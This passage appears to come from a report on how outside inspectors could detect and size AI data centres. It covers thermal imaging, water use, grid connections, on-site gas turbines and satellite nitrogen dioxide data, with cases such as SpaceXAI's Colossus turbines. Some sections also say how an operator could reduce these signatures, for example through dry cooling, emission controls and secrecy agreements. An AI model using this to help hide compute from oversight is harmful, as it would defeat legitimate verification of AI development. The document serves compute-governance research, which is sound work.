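Every object radiates energy, and warmer objects radiate more. Near room temperature, most of this radiation has wavelengths around 10 micrometres, about twenty times longer than visible light. The power it carries depends on the temperature T in kelvin (K), where a difference of 1 K equals a difference of 1 °C:

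*radiated power per square metre = ε × σ × T⁴*

Here σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. The emissivity ε is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits at the same temperature. It is close to 0.95 for concrete and most paints, but can be below 0.2 for bare metal. A shiny pipe therefore radiates little and mostly reflects the cold sky, so it looks colder than it is.

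At 27 °C (300 K), a perfect radiator gives off 459 watts per square metre, and each extra degree adds about 6.1 watts. A roof of 50,000 square metres that is 5 K warmer than its surroundings therefore radiates only slightly more than they do:

*50,000 m² × 5 K × 6.1 W/m² per K = 1.5 MW*

Moving air also carries heat away from the roof. The writer Andy Masley estimates the combined loss from outdoor surfaces in a light breeze at 10 to 15 watts per square metre per degree or more, or roughly 2.5 to 4 MW for this roof. If the site uses 100 MW, at least 96 MW has to leave some other way.

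Heat from the hall warms an insulated roof by much less than 5 K. If the hall is 10 K warmer than the air outside, ordinary modern insulation lets through about 2.5 watts per square metre. This warms the outer surface by about 0.2 K, much less than the change caused by a passing cloud.

Most of the heat from an air-cooled site leaves through its fans. *Turning down the heat from data centers* (ASU News, 2026) reports that Arizona State University researchers found cooling equipment at Phoenix data centres blowing out air 8–14 °C warmer than its surroundings. Removing 100 MW of heat with air warmed by 10 °C takes about 8,300 cubic metres of air per second. Satellites barely detect this air because their thermal cameras measure the ground at wavelengths to which air is nearly transparent. They detect instead the coils, fan blades and housings that the air has warmed.

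Cooling towers can be even harder to see in thermal images. On a hot, dry day, evaporation can make a tower's exhaust cooler than the surrounding air, so a tower removing 30 MW of heat may look cold. So although a thermal image can show that equipment is running, it is a poor basis for estimating megawatts.

### Mixed pixels

A pixel in a thermal image records roughly the average of everything inside it. If equipment 10 K warmer than its surroundings fills a tenth of a pixel, the pixel's temperature rises by about 1 K:

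*0.1 × 10 K = 1 K*

In an image with 100 m pixels, a tenth of a pixel is 1,000 square metres. That is about the total area of the fan openings for 100 MW of air cooling, assuming the air leaves at 8 metres per second. The example therefore describes a 100 MW site with all its fans in one pixel. At real sites, the fans are spread along the buildings, which weakens the signal in each pixel.

The table shows how much of each sensor's image those 1,000 square metres would fill. The aircraft and drone figures assume a camera with 640 pixels across a 40° field of view.

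| Sensor | Pixel width | Typical repeat | 1,000 m² of warm equipment fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS, on two NASA satellites | 1 km | Daily | 0.1% of a pixel |
| Landsat | 100 m | 16 days per satellite | 10% of a pixel |
| ECOSTRESS, on the International Space Station | 70 m | About 4 days | 20% of a pixel |
| HotSat | 3.5 m | When a customer orders an image | About 80 pixels |
| Aircraft at 1,000 m | 1.1 m | Any permitted flight | About 800 pixels |
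| Drone at 100 m | 11 cm | Any permitted flight | About 80,000 pixels |

The Landsat and ECOSTRESS figures come from *HeatMat* (2026) and *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026), two studies that compare models of local temperature with satellite data. *HeatMat* puts Landsat's accuracy at about 3 K. Comparisons between neighbouring pixels in one image are more precise, because the atmosphere affects both pixels in much the same way.

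The bigger problem is that ground temperature varies so much. Masley estimates that buildings and paving are 20–35 °C warmer than grass on a sunny day, so a new car park could easily cause an unexplained rise of 1 K in one Landsat pixel. At 3.5 m resolution, an analyst can see that the warm spots coincide with the fans.

Clouds block thermal images as they do ordinary photographs. *From physical surfaces to human-centric heat stress* (2026), a study of heat in Singapore, discards cloudy Landsat pixels before calculating temperatures. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises round-the-clock oversight "regardless of weather", which no thermal camera in orbit can provide.

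### HotSat and the Rockdale image

SatVu is a British company that sells thermal images from its HotSat satellites. Its first satellite worked for only about six months, from June to December 2023, according to the satellite directory eoPortal. HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026 (World Meteorological Organization, *Satellite: HOTSAT-2*) and began commercial service in June (SatNews, *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite*, 2026). HotSat-3 followed in early December (SatNews, *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises*, 2026), so the company now has two satellites in orbit. A competitor, Hydrosat (2026), has announced Osiris, a constellation that would cover the Earth daily.

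The best public example of thermal imaging at a computing site is SatVu's image of a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) reports that the image shows distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and distinguishes the active parts of the site from the dormant ones. An ordinary photograph would show the same equipment in both, whether or not it was running.

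SatVu released the image in December 2025 and described it as revealing "near-real-time activity". However, Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* points out that it came from HotSat-1, so it was about two years old. SatVu also sells such images to investors, and its announcement includes neither temperatures nor the operator's power records to test its interpretation. The image is good evidence that a camera with 3.5 m resolution can distinguish running units from idle ones, but it doesn't show how often an analyst would confuse the two. Because the site mines bitcoin, the image also illustrates how little heat reveals about what the computers are doing.

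A newer image suggests that the method can give early warning. HotSat-2 photographed the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude oil, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026). Refineries are much easier to detect than chillers because they contain furnaces. Gas turbines at an AI site would also be easier to detect because their exhaust is hundreds of degrees.

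HotSat is better suited to checking suspected sites than to searching for unknown ones. Each image covers 16 square kilometres, so photographing a country the size of China once would take about 600,000 images, all taken on clear days.

### Whether data centres warm the land around them

Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) reported in *The data heat island effect* that data centres warm the land for kilometres around them. If so, an outside observer could look for them in free, coarse satellite images. The researchers used satellite measurements of land surface temperature from 2004 to 2024, on a 500 m grid, to study 8,472 data centres outside dense cities. For each one, they removed seasonal variation and compared the temperature around the opening date with the average of the months before it.

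The land was 2.07 °C warmer on average after the data centres opened than during a five-year baseline, and the increase at individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. Marinoni and colleagues also found an average increase of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away, and some warming out to 10 km. The average barely changed when they used baselines of one to ten years, so slow climate warming can't account for most of the increase.

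The study had no comparison group, such as new warehouses, to separate the effect of the servers from that of putting up a building. Masley argues that waste heat is too weak to be the cause. A 100 MW data centre that delivered all its heat to the ground within 1.6 km would supply 12.5 watts per square metre. Keeping that ground 1.5 °C warmer, the increase the study found, would take at least 15 watts per square metre. But most of the heat rises and blows away, and Masley estimates that the 2–5% that reaches the ground would warm it by 0.02–0.05 °C.

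Most of the data centres in the study were also much smaller than 100 MW. In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, Peter Judge (2026) puts most of them at 10 to 20 MW and notes that operators fill them with servers gradually, which would not produce an abrupt rise in temperature. Judge works for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, but this doesn't affect the physical argument. Judge and Masley both attribute the warming to roofs and paving. Masley admits that he can't explain why it appears so suddenly when a data centre opens, though the opening dates in the database may be unreliable.

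A later study by Jiawei Jing and colleagues supplied the missing comparison, using 13 years of thermal satellite images of 12 data centres near Tokyo and of control sites (Harper, 2026, *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*). The ground at the data centres became 1.8–2.2 °C cooler by day because their roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. At night, when waste heat should be easiest to notice, the temperature change directly over the buildings was negligible, and whole clusters of data centres warmed by less than 0.3 °C. In drier and continental climates, the night-time warming began during construction, before the servers were on. Jing's team calculated that the facilities would have to release 6 to 43 times more heat than they can to cause warming on the scale Marinoni and colleagues reported.

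Jing works for a development company, which has an interest in this result. Still, the study has control sites and separates day from night, so it is much stronger evidence about waste heat. It also contradicts part of the critics' explanation, since they expected the new buildings to warm the land by day. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the effect depends on the materials, with a pale roof cooling a site and dark paving warming it. Either way, an observer with coarse images would mostly be measuring the effect of construction.

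Waste heat warms the air nearby. An Arizona State team led by David Sailor drove cars with fast temperature sensors upwind and downwind of four Phoenix data centres of 36 to 169 MW. In five surveys between June and October 2025, the downwind air was on average 0.7–0.9 °C warmer than the upwind air, and at most 2.2 °C warmer, according to Rediff's *How Data Centres Contribute To Urban Heat Islands* (2026). The team detected the effect up to 500 m from the sites.

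A rough calculation gives a similar result. If a wind of 3 metres per second mixes 100 MW of heat into a layer of air 500 m wide and 50 m deep, the air warms by about 1.1 °C. Once the plume has spread to 2 km wide and 200 m deep, the warming is only 0.07 °C. An inspector with a car could use this method to check a suspected site, but would already have to be close to it and know the wind direction.

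### Night, winter and start-up

Comparing several images helps to separate the heat of the machines from the effects of sunshine and building materials.

Thermal images taken at night avoid the effects of sunlight. *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* notes that surface and air temperatures are more closely related at night than by day, so a warm chiller should stand out better against its surroundings. Landsat 8 is poorly timed for this, because it crosses the equator at around 10 in the morning, local solar time. HotSat-2 passes over at about noon and midnight. Its cameras use mid-wave infrared, at wavelengths of roughly 3 to 5 micrometres. Shorter wavelengths allow a sharper picture from a telescope of a given size, but daytime images in this band include a good deal of reflected sunlight, which the midnight images avoid.

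Offices and hotels need most of their cooling in summer, while a training facility gives off nearly as much heat in January as in July. Warm cooling units on a winter night therefore suggest a building full of machines, although a cold store or a bitcoin mine would look similar.

For an outside observer, the most useful comparison is usually before and after start-up, because the building stays the same. A nearby building that hasn't changed can serve as a control for the weather:

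*effect of start-up = (site after − site before) − (control after − control before)*

This could reveal a project that moves into an existing factory with little visible construction. It would also help correct dating errors when a building looks finished weeks before its servers run. But the observer needs a clear image from before the servers started running, and HotSat-2 has been in service only since June 2026. Landsat's archive goes back decades, but at 100 m resolution only a large site with tightly packed equipment is likely to stand out.

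A domestic controller gains less from thermal images because it can read the electricity meter. It might still fly a drone over an industrial estate at night to find out which building on a shared power line is using the electricity.

### How much water evaporates

Evaporating a kilogram of water at about 20 °C takes 2.45 million joules, so a facility that rejected 100 MW entirely by evaporation would lose 41 kilograms a second:

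*100,000,000 W ÷ 2,450,000 J/kg = 41 kg/s*

*41 kg/s × 86,400 s = 3.5 million kg, or about 3,500 m³ a day*

Real towers evaporate somewhat less, because some of the heat leaves as warm air. In mild weather this might be a sixth of the total, and in winter it is more. But a tower takes in more water than it evaporates. Evaporation leaves dissolved minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the water and replace it. If they let the minerals reach four times their original concentration, a tower that evaporates 3,500 cubic metres a day takes in about 4,700 and discharges about 1,200.

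An inspector with meters on both pipes can turn this around:

*heat removed by evaporation = (water in − water out) × 2.45 million joules per kilogram*

The heat estimated from a site's water use indicates how hard the site is running, which a count of cooling towers can't show. Once the inspector subtracts water used for other purposes, such as irrigation, the estimate is a minimum, because it leaves out heat that warms the air. If a site declared 40 MW but steadily evaporated 3,500 cubic metres a day, its operator would have to explain why it was shedding more than twice the declared power as heat.

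The next table extends both examples to sites of different sizes. The values in the columns on thermal images hold if all the heat leaves as air 10 K warmer than its surroundings, and those in the last column hold if it all leaves by evaporation.

| Heat rejected | Area of fan openings | Rise in a Landsat pixel | HotSat pixels filled | Water evaporated per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 10 m² | 0.01 K | 1 | 35 m³ |
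| 10 MW | 100 m² | 0.1 K | 8 | 350 m³ |
| 100 MW | 1,000 m² | 1 K | 80 | 3,500 m³ |
| 1,000 MW | 10,000 m² | 1 K in each of ten pixels | 800 | 35,000 m³ |

A 10 MW site, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, uses about as much water as 300 American households. A water utility would notice a new customer of that size, but many factories and hospitals use as much. The site is far too small for Landsat and would fill only a few HotSat pixels.

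### Plumes, permits and rivers

Cooling towers sometimes produce a white plume. The air leaving a tower is warm and nearly saturated with water vapour, some of which condenses into droplets when the air mixes with colder air outside. Plumes are common on cold or humid days and rare on hot, dry ones. Epoch AI used a plume at Huawei's Horinger campus as evidence that a building was running. The absence of a plume is much weaker evidence that a building is idle, because the weather may be too warm or the site may use dry coolers. Some towers also heat their exhaust slightly before it leaves, which prevents most plumes but requires extra equipment and fan power.

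Heavy water use is also documented, because a large user needs a connection to the public supply or, in many places, permission to pump from a well or river. These documents can correct mistakes in interpreting images, such as Epoch AI's mistaken figure of 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a Wisconsin Public Radio report, based on records, that Microsoft's data centres would use up to 8.4 million US gallons (about 31,800 cubic metres) a year. Cooling towers removing 1.5 GW of heat would evaporate that much in about 14 hours.

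A cooling tower circulates much more water than it loses, so permits have to be read carefully. If the water cools by 5.6 °C in the tower, only about 1% of it evaporates on each pass. The 144,480 gallons a minute in the permit for Google's Omaha campus are circulating water, and treating them as consumption would overstate the site's water use about a hundredfold.

A site beside a river can avoid evaporative cooling by pumping river water through its heat exchangers and returning it warmer. Removing 100 MW with a temperature rise of 10 °C takes 2.4 cubic metres of water a second, about sixty times what evaporation needs. This heat would warm a river carrying 100 cubic metres a second by only 0.24 °C once fully mixed. Near the outlet, however, the warm water tends to float and spread across the surface, where a thermal camera can measure it directly. River water has a more even temperature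 than land, so a small difference is easier to spot.

Satellites can detect a plume of warm water only if it is wide enough to fill their pixels, and power stations and factories produce such plumes too. In the United States, the Clean Water Act treats heat as a pollutant, so a facility that discharges warm water into a river needs a permit. At least in a small river, an inspector could measure the temperature upstream and downstream of the facility and use the difference and the river's flow to calculate how much heat it releases.

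### Using less water takes more electricity

Operators often describe their cooling as "closed loop", meaning that the same water keeps circulating past the chips. This description isn't enough to determine how much water the site uses, because a closed loop can still pass its heat to an outdoor cooling tower, which evaporates water. The large water saving comes from replacing the tower with dry coolers.

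Dry coolers need much more air than evaporative cooling towers to remove the same amount of heat. Air that enters a tower at 25 °C and 50% relative humidity and leaves saturated at 32 °C absorbs about 60 kilojoules per kilogram, mostly through evaporation. Air that a dry cooler warms by 10 °C absorbs only 10 kilojoules per kilogram. A dry site therefore has to move about six times as much air, which requires more fans and more space.

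Hot weather widens the gap between the water temperatures that cooling towers and dry coolers can reach. When the air is 35 °C with 20% humidity, evaporation can cool a wet surface to about 19 °C, so a tower can supply water in the low twenties. A dry cooler can't cool water below 35 °C. The difference matters if the chips need coolant colder than a dry cooler can supply. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) cites a proposed industry roadmap based on coolant at 30 °C, which would require either evaporation or a chiller on such a day.

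A chiller that moves five units of heat for each unit of electricity uses 20 MW to remove 100 MW of heat, and the outdoor equipment must then reject 120 MW. Running it all year at $60 per megawatt-hour would cost about $10.5 million, around 0.3% of the $3.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building 100 MW of IT power. Most climates need chillers for only part of the year. Water use is therefore one of the cheaper signatures to reduce, but the site then draws more electricity, and its larger, warmer cooling plant is easier to observe from outside.

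Published averages can hide this trade-off. Al Kez and Foley (2025) report that cooling can take 30–50% of a data centre's electricity and up to 26 million litres of water a year. Evaporating that much water steadily over a year would remove only about 2 MW of heat, and a cooling share of 30–50% implies a PUE of at least 1.4 to 2.0, far above Google's 1.09. Figures like these probably describe small or older data centres. An inspector who applied them to a 100 MW training site with cooling towers would expect far too little water use.

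Selling the heat also reduces how much leaves through the cooling plant. *Recasting AI Data Centers as Engines for Carbon Removal* (2026), which proposes using waste heat to capture carbon dioxide from the air, assumes that 89% of the waste heat from servers with eight GPUs is usable, compared with 46% from servers without AI chips. A town's heating network could also take some of the heat, but it needs little in summer, so the site would still need enough cooling equipment for its full load. The buyer would also have its own pipes and heat meter, which could reveal the heat being sold.

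## Grid connections, on-site generators and the records they leave

A site that buys its electricity needs a grid connection, and the utility that owns the wires has to know how much power the site wants, where and from what date. The connection leaves traces on the ground and in the utility's files, often long before the chips arrive. A project can avoid the grid by generating its own power, but then it usually has to burn fuel on the site.

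### How a large load joins the grid

Voltage largely determines what a connection looks like, because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. For the three-phase supply that large customers use:

*current = power ÷ (1.73 × voltage)*

A 10 MW site draws about 290 amperes at 20 kilovolts (kV), a common voltage for local distribution, and a single underground cable circuit can carry that current. A 100 MW site would draw 2,900 amperes at the same voltage, and the cables would lose a good deal of energy as heat. At 138 kV it draws 420 amperes. A 100 MW site therefore usually connects to the high-voltage transmission network and has its own substation to lower the voltage.

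The table gives typical arrangements, though individual sites differ a lot, above all in how long they wait.

| Load | Usual supply | Traces on the ground | Traces on paper | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10–35 kV from an existing substation | A cable trench or pole line, small transformers | Connection request, supply contract, bills | Months to two years |
| 100 MW | 69–230 kV and a dedicated substation | Several large transformers, a line with towers | The same, plus a connection study and land rights for the line | One to four years |
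| 1 GW | 230–500 kV, often several lines | Switchyards, new transmission lines, sometimes new power stations | The same, plus regional grid plans and regulators' hearings | Three years to a decade |

In a connection study, engineers add the new load to a computer model of the grid and check which lines and transformers would overload, including when one of them fails. The utility and the customer then agree on who pays for the upgrades. Large transformers weigh 100 tonnes or more, and manufacturers have recently quoted delivery times of two to four years.

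A utility can build much faster when it hurries. One of the large substations at SpaceXAI's first Colossus site was only a plan in July 2024 and was supplying 142 MW by May 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

In satellite images, transformers distinguish a substation from a switchyard, which routes power without changing its voltage. Power lines and towers may lead to the site, but the last stretch to the data hall can run underground.

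Grid and utility records can reveal a planned load before the customer is publicly known. The grid operator MISO, which covers much of the central United States, reported announcements of new loads in 2024, many of which were large data centres, according to Epoch AI. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) reports that a Kentucky power cooperative's records from July 2025 mention a new customer, its name still secret, seeking transmission upgrades for a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031.

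### What the meter shows

Once the site is running, its meter records a large load that barely changes between day and night. Engineers measure this steadiness with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. An office building that empties in the evening might have a load factor of 0.4 or 0.5, while a site that only trains models could exceed 0.8. Cooling adds a small daily and seasonal swing. Training also causes much faster fluctuations, but ordinary billing meters miss them because they average over 15 minutes or an hour.

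Many other customers also have flat loads. Koopmanschap and Barten list large ones such as cryptocurrency mines, aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants, as well as smaller ones such as cold stores, telephone exchanges and supermarkets. They cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, given with 70% confidence, that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. That was probably an undercount even then, because it missed many company-owned and Chinese facilities. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of about 500 falls within the range. Neither estimate includes the past year's construction. In Texas alone, PBS's *We Saw What AI Data Centers Don't Want You to See* counts roughly 300 data centres of all sizes, with at least 100 under construction.

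Cryptocurrency mines are the facilities most easily mistaken for AI training sites, because they are also buildings full of chips that run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) identified 137 American mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The combined figure is half the total facility power of all the AI sites in Epoch AI's database. The EIA count dates from early 2024. The agency tried to improve it with a compulsory survey of miners that February, but the mining company Riot and a trade group sued, and within weeks the EIA dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers.

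A longer record of power use separates some of these customers. Bitcoin miners often switch off when electricity is expensive. Riot reported $31.7 million in credits for doing so in August 2023, several times what it earned from mining that month. A developer with billions of dollars' worth of AI chips has much less reason to interrupt a training run when power prices rise. A cold store uses more electricity in summer. A smelter using 400 MW produces around 250,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, so ore must be delivered and metal collected, whereas almost nothing enters or leaves a completed data centre by lorry. An inspector with a year of hourly readings and a view of the gate could therefore rule out many of the large candidates, although a bitcoin mine that never switches off would be harder to exclude.

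The method fails at 1 MW. Pilz and Heim's figures imply between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres of at least that size, and large hospitals and hotels also look similar at this scale. At 100 kW, there are millions of comparable sites in the United States alone.

### Illegal mining as a test

Illegal cryptocurrency mines show how well utilities and police find hidden computers in practice. Many steal their electricity by connecting ahead of the meter, and a utility can detect theft by comparing what it sends down a line with what its customers pay for:

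*unexplained power = power sent − power billed − expected losses*

Suppose a line carries 10 MW and the utility knows the line's normal losses to within 100 kW, or 1% of the power carried. It can't distinguish a theft of 75 kW from that error. If the utility also has a meter on the neighbourhood transformer, which might supply 500 kW, the same theft is 15% of the total and easy to detect.

Malaysia has the largest published record of electricity theft for cryptocurrency mining. Its energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that the utility Tenaga Nasional had found 13,827 premises using stolen electricity for mining since 2020, at a cost of 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion. At roughly 0.5 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the stolen electricity comes to about 9 terawatt-hours, an average of about 180 MW over the period. If a typical mine ran for a year before it was found, it used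 about 75 kW, less than a single modern AI rack. Investigators use smart meters, handheld sensors, tips from neighbours and drones with thermal cameras.

These figures show that a determined utility can find very small sites, but they don't show how many it missed, and the total loss implies that many mines ran for months. The thieves were also easier to catch than a paying customer would be, because theft leaves a gap between power sent and power billed. A hidden AI project that pays its bills leaves no such gap, so the utility would have to question whether an account registered to a cold store, for example, really belongs to one.

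In June 2021, when Iran was short of electricity and had just banned all cryptocurrency mining for the summer, police in Tehran seized 7,000 mining machines at an abandoned factory, their largest seizure until then. Machines of that period used between about 1.4 and 3.3 kilowatts each, so the factory could have drawn 10 to 20 MW.

Heat can reveal a site without identifying the equipment inside. In May 2021, police raided an industrial unit near Birmingham, England, after a drone detected a strong heat source. They expected to find cannabis plants under lamps but found about 100 bitcoin mining machines running on stolen power.

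The most worrying evidence for a searcher is that China, which has full control of its grid, apparently left a load larger than Colossus 2 running for months after it banned bitcoin mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where miners are from the internet addresses they use to connect to mining pools, the groups through which they share their earnings. By this estimate, China's share of the world's bitcoin mining dropped to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September, which at the time meant more than 2 GW. Miners don't move machines out of a country and back that fast, so many had probably stayed, disguised their addresses for two months and then stopped disguising them. Addresses are weak evidence of location, and some local officials may have knowingly let the mining continue. The load was also spread over many sites, which is much easier for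 miners, whose machines work independently, than for a training run.

### Generating power on site

Koopmanschap and Barten consider it "relatively straightforward at any scale" to escape power monitoring by generating electricity off the grid. Doing so does keep a facility out of the electricity records, but it makes the facility's other signatures considerably easier to detect.

A gas turbine is essentially a jet engine that drives a generator. A small or medium-sized one turns about 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity, and the rest leaves mostly as hot exhaust. For a site of 100 MW:

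*fuel burned = 100 MW ÷ 0.35 = 286 MW*

*heat lost at the turbines = 286 − 100 = 186 MW*

The site releases the other 100 MW through its cooling plant as usual. In total, it gives off almost three times as much heat as a site on the grid, much of it at several hundred degrees. The figures in the next table are based on 35% efficiency for gas, 40% for diesel engines, and lorries that hold 30,000 litres.

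| Site power | Exhaust heat from gas turbines | Gas per day | Or diesel lorries per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 19 MW | 69,000 m³ | 2 |
| 100 MW | 186 MW | 690,000 m³ | 20 |
| 1,000 MW | 1,860 MW | 6.9 million m³ | 200 |

Two fuel lorries a day would not attract much attention at an industrial site, but the two hundred needed for a gigawatt project would. A project that size therefore needs a pipeline, and the pipeline company meters the fuel it delivers. Solar panels need no fuel, but supplying 100 MW around the clock would take batteries and about 500 MW of panels, which would cover roughly 10 square kilometres.

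Off-grid power is becoming common for commercial reasons, mainly because developers don't want to wait for a grid connection. According to PBS, Texas has around 80 GW of gas power under construction, and about half of those plants will supply only data centres and never connect to the state's grid. One approved site in West Texas is to generate nearly 8 GW. Anyone can still photograph a gas plant, but in a state like Texas, the lack of a grid connection is not suspicious in itself.

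Turbines are fairly easy to recognise from above. The Federation of American Scientists describes neat rows of units with circular exhaust stacks and square air filters beside them. Counting the turbines gives their capacity but doesn't show whether they are running. When PBS flew a thermal drone beside Stargate Abilene, only one of the ten turbines was running.

### The turbines at Colossus

The best-documented case of undeclared generators at an AI site involves SpaceXAI, then called xAI. Most of the record comes from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a law firm that represents the company's opponents, which is a reason for caution about its legal claims, but the photographs are easy to check.

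The Memphis chamber of commerce announced the first Colossus site in June 2024 but gave little detail about its power supply. Residents noticed gas turbines arriving. On 1 August the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) asked the county health department for any permits and learned that it had none on file, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Photographs from a flight that SELC commissioned that spring showed 35 turbines at the site.

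The mayor of Memphis replied that only 15 of the turbines were running. An ordinary photograph couldn't show which ones were, so SELC sent up a second flight with a thermal camera. The images of 24 April showed that more than 30 turbines were hot. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* reported on a later video, from a camera that makes invisible gases visible, which showed what a retired Texas regulator called a "significant emission plume". After the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue in June, xAI removed the turbines for which it had not sought a permit. The county approved the other 15 in July, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

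An estimate of the plant's capacity based on the permit application would have been too low by more than half. The application described what the company wanted to run in the long term, and the extra turbines were there to supply power until the grid connection was ready.

xAI then did much the same for Colossus 2, just across the state line. In July 2025 an affiliate bought a former power station site in Southaven, Mississippi. That month the state's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines there would need no permit because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Between August and December the company installed 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 MW. By SELC's account, the first public sign that they were running was neighbours' complaints about noise in November, four months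 after the regulator learned of the plan.

In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency stated that even temporary turbines need permits. Almost two weeks later, a reporter's thermal drone filmed at least a dozen still running, and Floodlight published the footage in "A different set of rules". The plant kept growing, and WPLN, a public radio station in Nashville, later put it at 59 turbines and 1.4 GW. That roughly fits Colossus 2's 1,246 MW of IT power, so an outside observer could have made a fair estimate of the data centre's size from its turbines alone.

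Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines in March 2026, and the NAACP sued in April over the temporary ones. By July there were 69 temporary turbines, and SpaceXAI agreed with the state to remove them all by 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit and ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources". The state's permit board upheld the permit for the permanent turbines after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

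### Nitrogen dioxide from orbit

Residents and observers in chartered aircraft found the turbines in Tennessee and Mississippi. In a closed country, the search would have to start with satellites, and exhaust gas is one sign they can detect. The heat of a flame makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx). One of these, nitrogen dioxide, absorbs violet and blue light, so a satellite can measure the amount in the air below it by how much of that light is missing from reflected sunlight. The European instrument TROPOMI measures the whole world daily, with pixels several kilometres wide. NASA's TEMPO stays above North America and takes measurements every hour during daylight.

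Two studies from 2026 tested these instruments on Southaven. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) compared the air near the plant with similar places a little farther away:

*excess = nitrogen dioxide within 5 km − weighted average 10 to 20 km away*

The weights are higher for places with similar land use, traffic and earlier pollution. In TROPOMI's data, the excess stayed between 0.05 and 0.21 from 2019 to 2025. In 2026 it rose by 0.79 compared with the previous two years, while the median change at 655 other locations was 0.01. TEMPO also recorded an increase. Weather or a change in data processing is very unlikely to explain the rise, given two different instruments and so many comparison sites.

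The other study, *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026), estimated the plant's emissions from TEMPO's cloud-free images. It rotated each image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged the images over two weeks to cancel out random variation and leave the plume. The estimate was roughly 900 kilograms an hour, about 19 times the 47 kilograms an hour in the permit for the 41 permanent turbines, with a range of 11 to 26 times. A conventional gas plant nearby averaged 21 kilograms an hour.

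Legal estimates are lower than the satellite estimates. The lawsuit's original figure was 1,700 tons a year, or 176 kilograms an hour, but it covers only the first 27 turbines. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a newer allegation of more than 5,000 tons a year. That is at least 518 kilograms an hour, which is at the bottom of the satellite range.

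So satellites can detect one plant of this size if its exhaust contains enough NOx. The permanent turbines must have selective catalytic reduction, which mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst that turns most of the NOx into nitrogen and water. The same study concludes that TEMPO would detect nothing at the permitted rate. A gigawatt plant that obeys ordinary American pollution rules would therefore be missing from these maps. A project that can afford a gigawatt of AI chips can also afford the equipment and ammonia.

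Detection also depends on the size of the plant. If 1.4 GW of turbines produced 900 kilograms an hour, 100 MW of the same kind would produce about 64, barely above the level the study calls undetectable. The first Colossus site, with 35 turbines, seems to have been near the limit of detection. In an analysis for TIME, University of Tennessee researchers found that average nitrogen dioxide rose by 3% after June 2024 and that peak levels close to the site rose by 79%. Weather or traffic could easily cause a 3% change.

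Both Southaven studies also started from a known location. The closest precedent for a search without one is a catalogue by Beirle, Borger and colleagues, whose software automatically identified 1,139 point sources of NOx in TROPOMI's global data. An earlier version had a detection limit of about 400 kilograms an hour, so a plant emitting as much NOx as Southaven's might well have appeared in it. But the plant would have been listed among many power stations and factories, and pollution from a nearby city could have hidden it. Higher-resolution images might then locate the stack. *Detecting nitrogen dioxide from power plants with Sentinel-2* (2024) shows plumes from two Saudi power stations at resolutions of 10 and 60 m, although pale desert is about the easiest background for detecting them.

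### Permits and secrecy agreements

In the United States, even a site on the grid usually needs an air permit, because its backup generators burn diesel. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough to power the whole site, so the total capacity is a rough estimate of the site's peak power. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Epoch AI has also found useful details in a tax agreement.

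Total generator capacity is becoming a less reliable guide to the power capacity of the largest sites. Abilene has 62 diesel generators, according to PBS. Even at 3 MW each, they could supply only 186 MW, less than a quarter of the site's 824 MW of IT power. Plans also change after a permit is issued, and many local authorities don't put their files online.

Some permits involve no public notice. The first turbines at Abilene were approved under a Texas "permit by rule", a simplified approval that also covers car body shops and dry cleaners. The developers later applied for fuller permits as the site grew. A woman who lives next door learned from the PBS reporters that the plant was to expand from 10 turbines to 51.

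Companies also ask officials and landowners to sign non-disclosure agreements. NBC News reviewed more than 30 data centre proposals in 14 states and found that in most of them, local officials had signed such agreements and dealt with what looked like shell companies (see Kainz's article). Another study found agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres. In Mason County, Kentucky, a man who would not name himself or his client offered a farmer $10 million for his land. The state rejected requests for the project's records because its law protects companies that are still looking for a site.

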